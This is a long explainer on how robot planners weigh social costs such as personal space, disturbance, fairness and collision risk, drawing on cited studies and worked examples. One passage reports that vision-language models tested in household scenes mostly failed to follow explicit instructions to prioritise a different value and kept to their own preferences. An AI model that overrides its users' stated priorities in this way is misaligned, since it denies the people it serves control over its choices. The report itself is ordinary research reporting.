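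Those were two illustrative runs, and the full experiment was less encouraging. Thirty people carried empty boxes along a 17-metre corridor while the robot drove towards them or stood still. Lu randomly assigned each person to the standard or the sloping costmap, and to a robot that did or didn't look at them, with seven or eight people in each group. The costmap had no significant effect on walking speed (p = 0.43), and the questionnaire showed no significant differences. Lu calculated a statistical power of about 0.2, so an experiment of this size would miss a real effect of the size observed about four times in five. The results therefore don't establish whether the sloping cost is worth having.

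Having the robot look at people didn't help either. It alternated between looking at the walker for five seconds and looking ahead for five seconds. Lu expected this to reassure people that the robot had seen them, but they walked slightly slower instead, though not significantly. Lu suggests that people may have taken the look as an invitation to interact, or that the robot may have confused them by not looking where it was going.

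One clear difference was that people walked more slowly when the robot was moving, averaging 1.18 m/s compared with 1.25 m/s when it was parked (p < 0.003). Over 17 metres, the moving robot delayed each walker by about 0.8 seconds. Delay would make a useful cost term because the planner can add people's lost seconds to the robot's without converting units. The engineer would still have to decide whether a second of a nurse's time counts the same as a second of the robot's.

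Sometimes the shorter path is also the more natural one. *Natural Person-Following Behavior for Social Robots* (Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons, 2007) compared two ways for a robot to follow somebody. The robot could head towards the person's current position, which cuts corners, or retrace the path the person had walked. Participants in a pilot study rated heading towards the person as significantly more natural and human-like. The researchers thought retracing the path might still suit some situations and proposed a robot that switches between the two.

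### COMPANION: social conventions as costs

In *COMPANION*, Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi (2009) later put several of these wishes into one planner. They represent social conventions in the part of the software that plans the whole route, so the robot can prepare for a person well before it reaches them. They call the conventions constraints, but most are costs that the planner can trade against each other. Lu quotes their description of human conventions as "tendencies, rather than strict rules".

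For travelling around people, the main terms charge for these things:

- the length of the path
- closeness to obstacles
- entering a person's personal space
- passing a person on the left instead of the right
- departing from a default speed
- turning away from the current heading
- travelling in a direction the robot isn't facing

The penalties for changing speed and heading make the robot easier to anticipate, because it keeps to its course more. They also make its motion smoother.

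In *Social Robot Navigation*, Kirby (2010) shows in simulation that changing the relative weights of the cost terms, or substituting another culture's conventions, changes how the robot behaves. No single set of weights is correct, so an engineer who adopts the framework still has to decide how much intrusion into personal space is as bad as passing someone on the wrong side.

Suppose each metre of path costs 1, and somebody is standing close to the wall on the robot's right. Passing on the right adds 0.1 m to the path and takes the robot deep into the person's space, which costs 2.0. Passing on the left adds no distance and has a personal-space cost of only 0.3, but it breaks the convention of passing on the right. If breaking the convention costs 1, the robot goes left, because the total is 1.3 rather than 2.1. If an engineer raises that weight above 1.8 to make the robot more polite in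 open corridors, the robot will squeeze through the narrow gap between the person and the wall.

Kirby also tried the method on a real robot, Grace, which passed people in a hallway. People in a user study interpreted its behaviour according to human social norms and ascribed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved. The weights therefore affect how people judge the robot's character as well as their physical comfort. A robot that takes the short way past somebody may seem inconsiderate, even if the engineer was thinking only about path length.

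The conventions are easier to reuse than the parameter values. Lu tried to reproduce the Gaussian approach that Kirby had used successfully, but found that its parameters weren't robust and gave unpredictable behaviour in many scenarios. An engineer can use COMPANION's list of terms as a checklist, but should expect to find new weights for each robot and building.

Robohub's *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* describes a robot that learned in simulation, where its designers rewarded it for passing on the right and penalised it for passing on the left. Although the robot learned how to move, the designers had specified the correct side in the reward.

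### Coming up to somebody

In live trials of a robot bringing something to a person, most people disliked the robot coming straight at them from the front. Most preferred it to come from the left or right, with a small overall preference for the right. Lu reports that Dautenhahn and colleagues turned results from live trials into recommendations about closeness, visibility and places where the robot is hidden from view. Sisbot and colleagues then expressed the recommendations as Gaussian costs. A route that stays in the person's sight may cost less than a shorter one behind a bookcase, from which the robot would suddenly appear.

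A preference for being approached from the side conflicts with the shortest route whenever somebody sits facing the door. An engineer can add a cost term that is highest straight ahead of the person and lowest at the sides. Placing the goal beside the chair may be simpler, because a robot can rarely finish its approach from the side if the goal is directly in front of the person's knees.

The evidence doesn't support choosing the approach direction from a user's age, sex or background. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) reports a web experiment in which 930 people judged an industrial robot's approach direction, range of movement, rotation, smoothness and speed. Earlier work had suggested that gender and prior experience affect the preferred approach direction, but the experiment did not confirm either effect. Academic background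 and affinity for technology didn't matter either. The sample was large, but watching an industrial robot on a web page is quite different from having a robot drive up to your armchair, and for a robot that does this, an engineer would do better to ask the person it will approach.

### Speed and smoothness

Of the things users want from a robot, the usual cost terms serve speed best. In *Text2Interaction* (2024), a robot arm picked up a screwdriver and handed it to each of 18 participants. Half chose the intermediate controller setting and half chose the expert one, which suggests that people generally prefer a faster robot for that task. The researchers had shown everyone the robot's safety system beforehand, so the result may not apply to people who don't know how the robot protects them.

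In the same study, 17 of the 18 participants preferred a plan that took account of people's preferences to a baseline that optimised only for completing the task. Two thirds also liked the robot's behaviour better when it followed their own instructions than when it followed preferences the researchers had chosen in advance. An engineer could take this as a reason to let users change even a good default.

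People may also want opposite things. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, includes both "speed up" and "slow down" among its eight preferences about motion, along with moving higher and staying close to the ground. For these features, designers have to learn from users the sign of the weight as well as its size. A cost on time, for example, would work against a user who wants a slower robot.

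Smoothness conflicts with speed. If a robot makes the same movement in half the time, its acceleration is four times as high at every point and its jerk eight times as high. A cost that adds up squared acceleration over the movement rises by a factor of 8, and one that adds up squared jerk by a factor of 32. The weight on smoothness therefore also determines how long the person waits, unless the planner can find a gentler path.

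How smooth a robot's motion should be seems to depend on the job and the person. Hertel, Nguyen, Cabrera and Azadeh studied this in a 2026 paper in the journal *Robot Learning*. In their first study, 10 people chose from a limited set of ways for a robot arm to carry out a task. The options lay on a Pareto front, meaning that none could be improved on one objective, such as smoothness, without getting worse on another. A person who picks one of these options is choosing how much of one objective to give up for another, without seeing any numbers.

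In the main study, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore the options for several tasks. A news release from the publisher, ELSP, titled *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, describes the procedure. A participant first demonstrated a task, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher, and the robot reproduced it. Over several rounds, the robot adjusted its estimate of what the participant preferred. The participant then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse the preference it had learned.

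The preference often didn't carry over from one task to another, with significant differences in how smooth people wanted the motion to be. It also varied from person to person. This suggests that setting weights is more than technical tuning. All the options on a Pareto front are efficient in the engineering sense, so somebody who cared only about technical quality would have little reason to prefer one. The participants did have preferences, and no single set of weights would have satisfied all of them.

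Hertel and colleagues also found some shared preferences, including a general desire for smooth and efficient motion. An engineer could therefore start with a fairly smooth default and let people adjust it. The study was small and covered only short tasks with a robotic arm, so it provides little evidence about a robot that drives past people all day. It also doesn't show whether people would make the same choices a month later.

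The study's most useful finding for an engineer may be that people didn't demonstrate the motion they preferred. They wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. A demonstration is good evidence of where the dish should go, but weaker evidence of how the arm should travel. The study contradicts the assumption that users want the robot to copy the style of human movement.

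Preferences can also depend on each other. *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites evidence that the distance a person finds comfortable changes with how threatening and how smooth the robot's motion seems. A weighted sum with one term for distance and another for smoothness can't express this, because the penalty for a 30 cm gap is the same whether the arm glides or jerks. The engineer would need to add a term that combines the two, such as jerk multiplied by closeness. People would then have to answer more questions, comparing gentle and abrupt motions at several distances.

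### Who does the work

When a person and a robot do a job together, a plan can be quick and still leave the person with an irritating part of it. HATP, the Human Aware Task Planner, has explicit costs for this. Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, in *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, score a plan as follows:

S(P) = sum of the costs of all actions + sum of the penalties for all broken social rules

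The planner searches for a plan with a low score. Each action has a cost for each agent that can do it. This cost combines how useful and how difficult the action is, and it can depend on the situation. If someone can carry plates but dislikes it, setting a high cost for that person to carry them steers the planner towards plans in which the robot carries the plates.

The penalties cover patterns that no single action would reveal, including sequences of actions, which PDDL's standard action costs can't charge for. HATP has six kinds of rule:

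| Kind of rule | What brings a penalty |
|---|---|
| Undesirable state | For example, the robot holds food and a cleaning product at the same time |
| Undesirable sequence | For example, the robot puts something down and the person immediately has to pick it up |
| Bad decomposition | A poor way of doing a task when a better one is available, such as putting an object inside a piece of furniture instead of on top |
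| Effort balancing | One partner does much more of the work than the other |
| Intricacy | The person and the robot have to wait for each other too often |
| Legibility | The outline of the plan is too complicated for the robot to explain to the person |

Montreuil and colleagues illustrate the method with a man, Bob, who is at the sofa and wants a drink there. The robot is at the door, the glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on the table. Bob must end up at the sofa with the glass and the bottle. The example has penalties for putting the bottle on the sofa, for leaving the cupboard open, and for making Bob pick up something the robot has just put down.

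An existing planner called SHOP2 first solved the problem with action costs but no social penalties. In the best plan it found in 30 seconds, Bob did bits of several tasks without finishing any, and he and the robot repeatedly waited for each other. The robot delivered the bottle by putting it on the sofa, so Bob had to pick it up. With the penalties, HATP produced a plan in which Bob got the glass and the robot did almost everything needed to bring the bottle. Its full search took about 16.5 seconds. When Bob said in advance that he would get the glass and wanted the robot to bring the bottle, HATP reached the same plan in 3.9 seconds.

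Each penalty sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to avoid the penalized action. Suppose that putting the bottle down and picking it up costs 2 in total, while handing it over directly costs 3 because the robot has to line up with Bob's hand. Without a penalty, the robot puts the bottle down, but any penalty above 1 on doing so makes it hand the bottle over.

The second plan does look easier to live with, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the plans came from different planners. Running HATP with every penalty set to zero would have been a cleaner test. The researchers also judged the plans themselves, without a real person in Bob's role. They were still developing the evaluation of social rules and had not yet put HATP on a robot.

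A more basic question is whether Bob wanted the improved plan. He was at the sofa and wanted a drink, and the plan sends him to the cupboard. Suppose the robot could do everything at a cost of 10, while sharing the work would cost 6 for the robot and 5 for Bob, or 11 in total. Without a fairness penalty, the robot does it all. Now add a penalty equal to a weight times the difference in effort, which is 10 when the robot does everything and 1 when they share. A weight of only 0.12 is enough to make the planner choose the shared plan, and Bob has to get up.

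Equal effort may suit two people clearing a table, but it's an odd rule for somebody who has asked to be served. HATP's context-dependent costs can address this. If Bob is on crutches and his share costs 15 instead of 5, the weight has to exceed 11 before the planner assigns him the trip to the cupboard. The planner can account for the crutches only if somebody has included them in its input.

People don't always want the robot to take on as much work as possible. *Maximising Coefficiency* builds on the observation that people working together tend to act "coefficiently", trying to keep the joint effort low instead of sparing only themselves or only their partner. It reports a test of a handover system based on this idea, in which a robot handed 12 people a mug for making coffee. With a cost on total effort, a robot might leave the mug slightly farther from the person if reaching closer would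 be much harder for the robot. A cost that balances effort would also take into account who had done more of the work so far. The engineer has to choose between these two costs, although either could reasonably be called "fairness".

### How often researchers check with people

Many cost terms are available, but researchers do not seem to test them routinely on the people they are meant to serve. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that proposed navigation algorithms between January 2020 and July 2025. The papers came from a search of one large engineering database for work on social navigation, so all 85 concerned robots that move among people, but 38 used no social metric. The most common non-social measures were success, time, collisions and path length, much the same quantities that engineers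 put into a planner by default.

Where papers did use social metrics, the four most common were the closest distance to a person, the share of the path that respected personal space, the cost of entering that space and the estimated risk of collision, all of which concern closeness or collision. Researchers have proposed measures of other behavior that matters to people, such as the robot's speed while it is too close to somebody or how often it cuts in front of a walker, but fewer papers use them. A planner can therefore score well on the common social measures and still move in ways that people find abrupt or hard to predict.

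Only 16 of the papers (18.9%) surveyed people on site. Ten asked only about the paper's own method, so only six could show whether people preferred it to an existing algorithm. Chhetri and colleagues note that on-site surveys have some of the strongest support among researchers, but that their cost often makes large, reproducible ones unfeasible. In Lu's corridor experiment, for example, even 30 participants were too few to detect the effect under study.

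Chhetri and colleagues found some papers that combined several metrics into a weighted average, all with arbitrary weights. The choice of weights can decide which planner wins. Suppose one robot crosses a room in 20 seconds and keeps 0.4 m from people, while another takes 25 seconds and keeps 1 m away. If the score is the time in seconds minus a weight times the distance in metres, and lower is better, the faster robot wins with a weight of 8 and the slower one wins with a weight of 9. A researcher who never asked the people in the room has no good reason to prefer either weight.

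## Setting the weights and deciding what may not be traded

An engineer who has asked people what they want still has to turn their answers into numbers. Suppose a robot carries a glass of water across a living room to somebody at the dining table while another person watches television. Route A runs straight past the screen, route B goes round behind the sofa, and route C crosses the edge of the viewer's sight. The engineer gives each route a disturbance score, which grows for as long as the robot is in view and grows faster near the screen, and writes:

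cost = time in seconds + w × disturbance

| Route | Time | Disturbance | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 1 | Cost at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 s | 10 | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| C | 17 s | 6 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| B | 20 s | 2 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

The weight w is the most extra time, in seconds, that the robot will take to avoid one point of disturbance. Route B takes 8 seconds longer than route A and causes 8 fewer points of disturbance, so the robot chooses A when w is below 1 and B when w is above 1.

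No value of w makes the robot take route C, because C has a lower cost than A only if w is above 1.25 and a lower cost than B only if w is below 0.75. Yet C is quieter than A and faster than B, and no other route is both quieter and faster than C. A household that finds A intrusive and B slow might well choose C, but the engineer can't get the robot to choose it by adjusting w.

On a graph of time against disturbance, A and B lie on the line where the two add up to 22. C adds up to 23, so it lies just beyond that line, farther from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler from the origin towards the points. The weight sets the ruler's slope, and at every slope the ruler touches A or B before it reaches C. If C took 15 seconds instead of 17, it would lie on the near side of the line and have the lowest weighted sum for any w between 0.75 and 1.25.

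The same thing happens with any number of features. Minimizing a weighted sum can find only the options on the outer edge of the Pareto front and misses those in its dents (non-convex parts). Wilde and colleagues point out that such dents appear even in simple rooms, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has to choose between quite different routes.

C matters because a planner with a fixed w doesn't alternate between A and B, and a person watching one film gets 10 points of disturbance or 2, not the average. If the robot did alternate each evening, it would average 16 seconds and 6 points, which is a second faster than C for the same disturbance. Someone who cared only about long-run averages would then have no use for C.

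### Minimising the worst feature

Another rule is to compare each route with the best available value of each feature, here 12 seconds for time and 2 points for disturbance. Route A exceeds these by 0 and 8, B by 8 and 0, and C by 5 and 4. If the planner minimises the larger of the two excesses, A and B score 8, C scores 5, and the robot takes C.

This rule still weighs time against disturbance, because it counts one second of excess time as equal to one point of excess disturbance. If the engineer multiplies the excess disturbance by w, C wins for any w between 0.625 and 2. The winning route can also change because of a route the robot doesn't take. Suppose somebody moves the coffee table and opens a 6-second route with a disturbance of 20. The best time is now 6 seconds, so C exceeds it by 11. Route A has a worst excess of 8 and wins, although nothing about A or C has changed.

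Wilde and colleagues study a version without this problem, the weighted maximum:

cost = the larger of time and w × disturbance

At w = 2, A and B each cost 20 and C costs 17. The planner picks C for any w between 1.7 and about 3.3. Adding a very small multiple of the ordinary sum breaks ties. With this rule, every route that no other route beats on all counts is picked for some choice of weights. Wilde and colleagues tried 200 random sets of weights in each of several simulated problems. Around two simple obstacles, the weighted maximum found 17 distinct solutions and the weighted sum found 9. On a larger map with 1,000 points, the weighted maximum found 40 and the weighted sum found 11.

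An engineer can't carry a weight over from one rule to the other. At w = 1.5, the sum selects B and the maximum selects A. Under the maximum, w no longer sets a rate of exchange between the two terms, because only the larger one counts. At w = 2, the disturbance on route C could rise from 6 to 8, enough for the viewer to notice, and the route's cost would stay at 17 apart from a small change from the tie-break.

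The maximum is also harder to compute. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the lowest-cost path to each place, which is safe for sums but not for a maximum. Suppose w = 1, and one path to the middle of the room takes 6 seconds with 2 points while another takes 3 seconds with 5 points. The second costs less so far, 5 against 6. But if the rest of the trip adds 2 seconds and 4 points, the totals are 8 for the first path and 9 for the second, so the planner has to keep both. Wilde and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard on graphs, so no known algorithm is fast on every map. However, with a limit of 50 stored paths per place and an estimate of the remaining cost, their search came within 0.1% of the best cost in under half a second on average, on a map of 2,000 places.

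Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) made the search faster still in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*. Their method starts with a complete path, cuts out a stretch, and reconnects the ends using an ordinary weighted sum, with weights that vary between attempts. They tested it on a simulated seven-joint arm in a kitchen, which had to take a short path, keep its hand low and stay away from the stove. The method took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with over 17 minutes for the exact method, and its paths came within about 1% of the exact method's cost.

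Kalavadia and colleagues also proved that, with n features, the path a weighted sum picks has a weighted maximum at most n times the lowest possible under the same weights. In the living room at w = 2, the sum picks B, with a maximum of 20 against 17 for C, so an engineer with two features may decide the sum is good enough. Both groups tested their methods only in simulation. They showed that many more trade-offs are available but did not ask people whether they would choose them.

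### How units and scales change a weight

Suppose the engineer chooses w = 0.8 and the robot takes route A. A colleague then doubles the number of time steps per second to make the motion smoother. If the planner adds up disturbance at each step, every disturbance score doubles. The total for route A is now 12 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 and the total for route B is 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 23.2, so the robot switches to B even though nobody changed w. Changing the time term from seconds to minutes would have a larger effect, making each point of disturbance count 60 times as much relative to time.

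Normalising the features, a common remedy, can cause the same trouble. An engineer might divide each feature by its range among the available routes, so that each runs from 0 to 1. In this living room, time and disturbance both have a range of 8, so equal weights make one point of disturbance worth one second. In a room where the quiet route takes only one second longer and still saves 8 points, equal weights make the two routes tie, so a point is worth only an eighth of a second. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, list among the main drawbacks of weights that they depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often need normalising. Dividing by a fixed range, chosen once for all rooms, at least keeps the trade-off between time and disturbance constant.

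The shape of a scale matters as well as its units. Ten points of disturbance in one trip may be more than five times as annoying as two. If the engineer squares the disturbance before multiplying it by w, C wins for w between about 0.078 and 0.094. So C was excluded under the original sum partly because of how the engineer chose to measure disturbance. But the square of the total isn't a sum of step costs along the path, so Dijkstra's algorithm and A* no longer work on it directly.

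An easy precaution is to write the unit next to the weight, as in "0.8 seconds per point", and to keep the three routes as an automatic test. The colleague who changed the time step would then have seen the test fail.

### Asking for points of indifference

Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues, in *Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios with Heterogeneous Costs and Durations*, give a weight a meaning that people can answer questions about. Their planner divides kitchen work between a person and a robot and minimises

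α × duration of the plan + (1 − α) × total cost of the actions

They interpret the cost of a person's action as the extra time the person would accept to avoid doing it. If the action costs x, the person would let the whole job take x × (1 − α)/α longer. With α = 0.8, a cost of 20 for cleaning the floor means the person would accept 5 more units of time to avoid it.

An engineer can use the same idea in reverse by showing somebody route A and a quiet route with a disturbance of 2, then varying how long the quiet route takes. Suppose the person prefers the quiet route at 20 seconds, prefers A at 32, and can't decide at 26. They would accept 14 extra seconds to avoid 8 points of disturbance, so w = 14/8 = 1.75. The answer may depend on the starting time, so it is worth repeating the questions from the slowest time down.

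Comparing a second pair of routes shows whether one weight is enough. If w is 1.75, a route with a disturbance of 6 should tie with A at 12 + 4 × 1.75 = 19 seconds. If the person would accept 24 seconds instead, they value the first four points of relief at 3 seconds each and the next four at only half a second each. No single w can describe that, so the engineer should change the scale before adjusting the weight. A robot can also infer w from what people do, but asking a few questions takes less effort, and the person knows what they are being asked.

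How close a weight is to the right value is a poor guide to how good the resulting path will be. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) give an example in which a user weights path length and jerk at 0.5 each. Two estimates of these weights, 0.4 and 0.6 in one and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, are equally far off. On one task, the best path has a cost of 5.84 under the user's weights, while the estimates produce paths with costs of 5.92 and 6.36 respectively. With a different goal, only the second estimate produces the best path. An engineer therefore does better to check which route each plausible weight produces. In the living room, weights of 1.75 and 3 both produce route B, so the engineer doesn't need to choose between them yet.

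### Four ways to protect something

There are some things people don't want to trade for anything, or think they don't. Suppose the household insists that the robot must not drive into the viewer's feet.

A large penalty, such as Nav2's collision cost, is the easiest protection to write. Suppose the engineer sets the penalty for a bump at 1,000 seconds and the planner multiplies this by the chance of a bump. A shortcut past the sofa saves 2 seconds and adds a one in a thousand chance of a bump, for an expected penalty of 1 second, so the robot takes it. After a thousand trips it has saved about 33 minutes and, on average, hit somebody's feet once. Many households would refuse that trade if asked, but the planner accepts it because it evaluates each trip separately. With a penalty of 10,000 seconds, the robot would still take the shortcut if the chance of a bump were below one in 5,000. Small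 gains can also add up across people. If a plan gets drinks to ten guests two minutes sooner each, the total saving of 1,200 seconds outweighs the 1,000-second penalty even for a certain bump.

The form of the penalty matters too. Suppose the robot should stay a metre from the viewer, and each metre it intrudes saves 10 seconds. With a penalty of w seconds per metre of intrusion, the robot keeps the full metre once w is above 10. If the engineer squares the intrusion, which makes the cost function smoother, the robot intrudes by 5/w metres. The intrusion is 5 cm at w = 100 and 5 mm at w = 1,000, but it never reaches zero. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves for a large class of planning problems that no finite weight on a squared penalty makes the planner fully respect a rule that stands in the way of some gain.

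A hard constraint can't be traded against other goals, so it may leave the robot with no permitted path. If the household forbids the robot to cross the viewer's line of sight and a toy blocks the way behind the sofa, the robot stands still with the glass. In crowds this is known as the freezing robot problem. According to *TASC* (2026), a planner that doesn't model how people make room for a robot comes to classify every way forward as unsafe. *U-OBCA* (2026) notes that even small uncertainties about positions can leave a planner without a feasible path. Standing still can itself cause harm if the robot is in a doorway. A constraint also ignores differences of degree. With a minimum distance of 50 cm, the planner treats 51 cm as no worse than two metres and 49 cm as no better than a collision.

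A robot that follows a strict priority order of rules always has an action to choose. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the ranking is complete, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and looks at the next one only to break a tie. The system deliberately has no concept of an infeasible problem, so when every outcome is bad, the car takes the least bad one.

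In the living room, a robot whose rulebook ranks disturbance above time picks B. It would also pick a ten-minute route with a disturbance of 1.9, because the slightest gain on the higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower one. Staying in the kitchen disturbs nobody, so the robot will freeze there unless a rule about delivering the glass ranks above disturbance or the planner considers only plans that reach the table. In an overtaking example, Censi and colleagues put the rule against being blocked at the top.

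A strict order is more reasonable when the rule has a tolerance. If the rule counts only disturbance above 6 points, route A exceeds the limit by 4 points, while B and C both comply. Time then decides between B and C, and the robot takes C. The clearance rule in one of nuTonomy's experiments likewise counts only the distance by which the car falls short of a threshold. Choosing the threshold is now the value judgement, and the household may find a threshold easier to discuss than a weight.

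The order of the rules can contain judgements that surprise people. In one experiment, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane, and can't stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. If the rulebook gives higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stays in its lane and has the faster collision. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices, and that regulations should set priorities about safety and liability after a public debate.

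Rulebooks don't remove weights completely, since rules of equal rank can be combined in a weighted sum. They also grow long. Cars from nuTonomy used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including a rule against scaring farm animals.

Halder and colleagues point out that in general no set of ordinary weights, such as 100 for safety, 10 for traffic law and 1 for comfort, is equivalent to a strict order. Their planner instead rounds each violation to a whole number and combines the results into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. A decimal version for the living room could use the first digit for disturbance, in steps of 8 points, and the next two for time. A becomes 112, B 020 and C 017, so C wins with the lowest number. Because of the rounding, small differences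 on the higher rule count as ties, and the lower rule then breaks them.

Hajieghrary and colleagues worked out when weights can reproduce the priority order exactly, and tested this in simulated driving with 25 rules. In nine of the eleven types of scenario they could calibrate, the right weights for the three levels were nearly equal, far from 100 to 10 to 1. No single set of weights stayed right for a whole episode, and half were wrong by the next time step. So an engineer who tunes weights until a robot seems to respect a priority has matched it only in the moments tested.

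The last option is a limit on risk, which accepts that no motion near people is perfectly safe. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) minimises an ordinary cost while keeping the probability of a collision below a threshold at each time step. A limit per step can allow more risk than it appears to, because the risk accumulates. If the threshold is 1% and the risks at different steps are independent, a trip of 50 steps can have a collision risk of almost 40%. A planner that saves time by taking risks will also take as much risk as the limit allows. Even a limit of 1% per trip permits about 36 collisions a year at ten trips a day.

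Overestimating the risk makes the robot freeze again. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) adds up the probabilities of colliding with each person nearby, which gives an upper bound on the true risk. With three people on a sofa and a 0.5% chance of hitting each, the sum is 1.5%, so a robot with a 1% limit stops, even though the true risk could be as low as 0.5% if the same wheel slip would cause all three collisions. The planner in that paper turns the limit into a soft cost, which lets the robot keep moving but also lets the planner trade the risk against other costs again.

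A sensible design would combine these methods to protect the viewer's feet. A constraint or a top-ranked rule can prohibit plans in which the robot runs into a person, a risk limit can account for uncertainty about where the person's feet will be, and a stated fallback, such as waiting beside the wall and asking for room, can apply when no path is left. The disturbance from crossing in front of the television can stay in the weighted sum.

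### Whether constraints are duties

Moral philosophers distinguish consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) argue that minimising a cost corresponds to consequentialism and imposing a constraint to deontology, because a constraint is a rule that no gain can override. They write that penalising a collision a million times more heavily than a turn of the steering wheel obscures this difference, and that very large weights can also make a controller behave erratically. They propose using constraints for avoiding collisions and costs for traffic laws, because human drivers already weigh those laws against other aims, for instance when they cross a double yellow line to get round a parked van.

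Conflicts between duties are one test of the argument. In a simulation by Gerdes and Thornton, an obstacle blocks the lane and the car treats both lane boundaries as hard constraints. The car brakes and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. Gerdes and Thornton propose converting each constraint into a very high cost when the car can't satisfy all of them. The weights then determine which duty gives way, so the duties hold only while they are compatible. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge this and call the result a hybrid.

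The analogy is harder to test when a penalty and a constraint produce the same behaviour. In the example with the one-metre distance, a penalty above 10 seconds per metre and a constraint produce the same path, so nobody watching the robot could say whether it was weighing consequences or following a rule. The behaviour differs only when intruding saves more time than the penalty adds. If intruding saved 50 seconds per metre, a robot with a penalty of 20 would come closer and a robot with a constraint wouldn't. So we can draw a prediction from the analogy, but it concerns situations the engineer may never have tried.

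A duty also concerns what the agent itself does. Suppose the robot could nudge one person to stop a trolley from rolling into two others. A cost that adds up everybody's injuries favours the nudge, but a duty not to hit people forbids it. A constraint can express either view, depending on whether it covers the robot's own collisions or all the harm in the room. Gerdes and Thornton constrain only the vehicle's own actions, requiring that it not start a collision. Their rule resembles a duty far more because of this choice than because it is written as a constraint, since constraints can also express an engine's limits.

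Finally, most constraints contain a number that somebody chose by weighing consequences. An engineer who sets a minimum distance of 50 cm instead of 80 because the hallway is narrow has traded comfort for access before the planner starts. The analogy is still useful for asking a household whether any amount of saved time would make a given behavior acceptable. If the answer is no, the behavior should be ruled out by a constraint rather than given a weight.

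### Whose weights count

The viewer isn't waiting for the water, and the person at the table isn't watching the film. Suppose the questions about indifference give w = 1.5 for the viewer and w = 0.5 for the person at the table. The viewer wants B and the other person wants A. Measured by each person's own cost, this is what they lose when the robot doesn't take their favourite route:

| Route | Viewer's loss | Loss of the person at the table |
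|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 0 s |
| C | 3 s | 3 s |
| B | 0 s | 4 s |

At the average weight of 1, A and B tie and C comes last. Under either A or B, one person bears the whole loss. Under a rule that minimises the largest loss, the planner picks C, which splits the loss evenly but raises the total from 4 seconds to 6. Alternating between A and B is better than always choosing any one option, because each person loses 2 seconds on average, but the robot has to remember whose turn it is. All of this assumes that a second lost by one person counts the same as a second lost by the other, which can't be established from the numbers.

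Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the viewer claims a weight of 5 to get B, the person at the table can claim 0, and the viewer can respond with a higher number. With three or more people, using the median weight resists this better, but it lets two people who never watch television outvote one who watches it every evening.

Much research avoids the problem by assuming a single user. In *COMMET* (2025), a home robot may find another person occupying the space it needs, or trying to give it a different command. A language model then uses five earlier cases to predict what the user would prefer, and picks a response on that basis. The other person's preferences are not considered.

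In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) represent a disagreement between a caregiver and a care recipient as a network of arguments. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, and other arguments support or attack it. In the living room, "take the quiet route" might start at 0.5, with support of 0.8 from "the film is on" and an attack of 0.3 from "she is thirsty". Their formula raises its strength to 0.6. If the glass contains medicine and the attack grows to 0.9, the strength falls just below 0.5. People can see which argument decided the outcome, which is hard with an averaged weight. But somebody still has to set the starting scores, and the paper's analysis of a case study shows that those scores can change the outcome.

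Handing the decision to a general-purpose AI model doesn't get rid of the weights either. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models used by robotics researchers on 8,707 household scenes in which values conflict. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying, and the robot can clean the floor or comfort her. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When instructed to prioritise a value that went against their usual preference, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. An engineer can change w in a text file in a few seconds, but a direct instruction usually failed to override these preferences. Language models wrote the scenes and people's reactions, so the benchmark can show a model's priorities but not what a real household would want.

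A household can settle much of this without a formula if it separates the decisions. Anyone could have a veto over decisions that affect their own body or bedroom, and the engineer would write each veto as a constraint. For the rest, the people who live there can agree on the weights or take turns, and somebody should be able to change the setting when, for example, they are watching a film. Guests are harder to include because the robot will drive past them before anyone has asked for their preferences.

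## Testing a hand-written cost in rooms its author did not foresee

The people in the living room chose their weights by watching the robot in one room. Suppose the cost also has a noise term that adds v seconds for each metre driven over tiles, and that all three routes to the dining table cross the same two metres of tile. The term then adds 2v seconds to every route, so the robot makes the same choice whether v is 0 or 100. The engineer learns nothing about v from tuning in that room, and v stays at its initial value, say 0.

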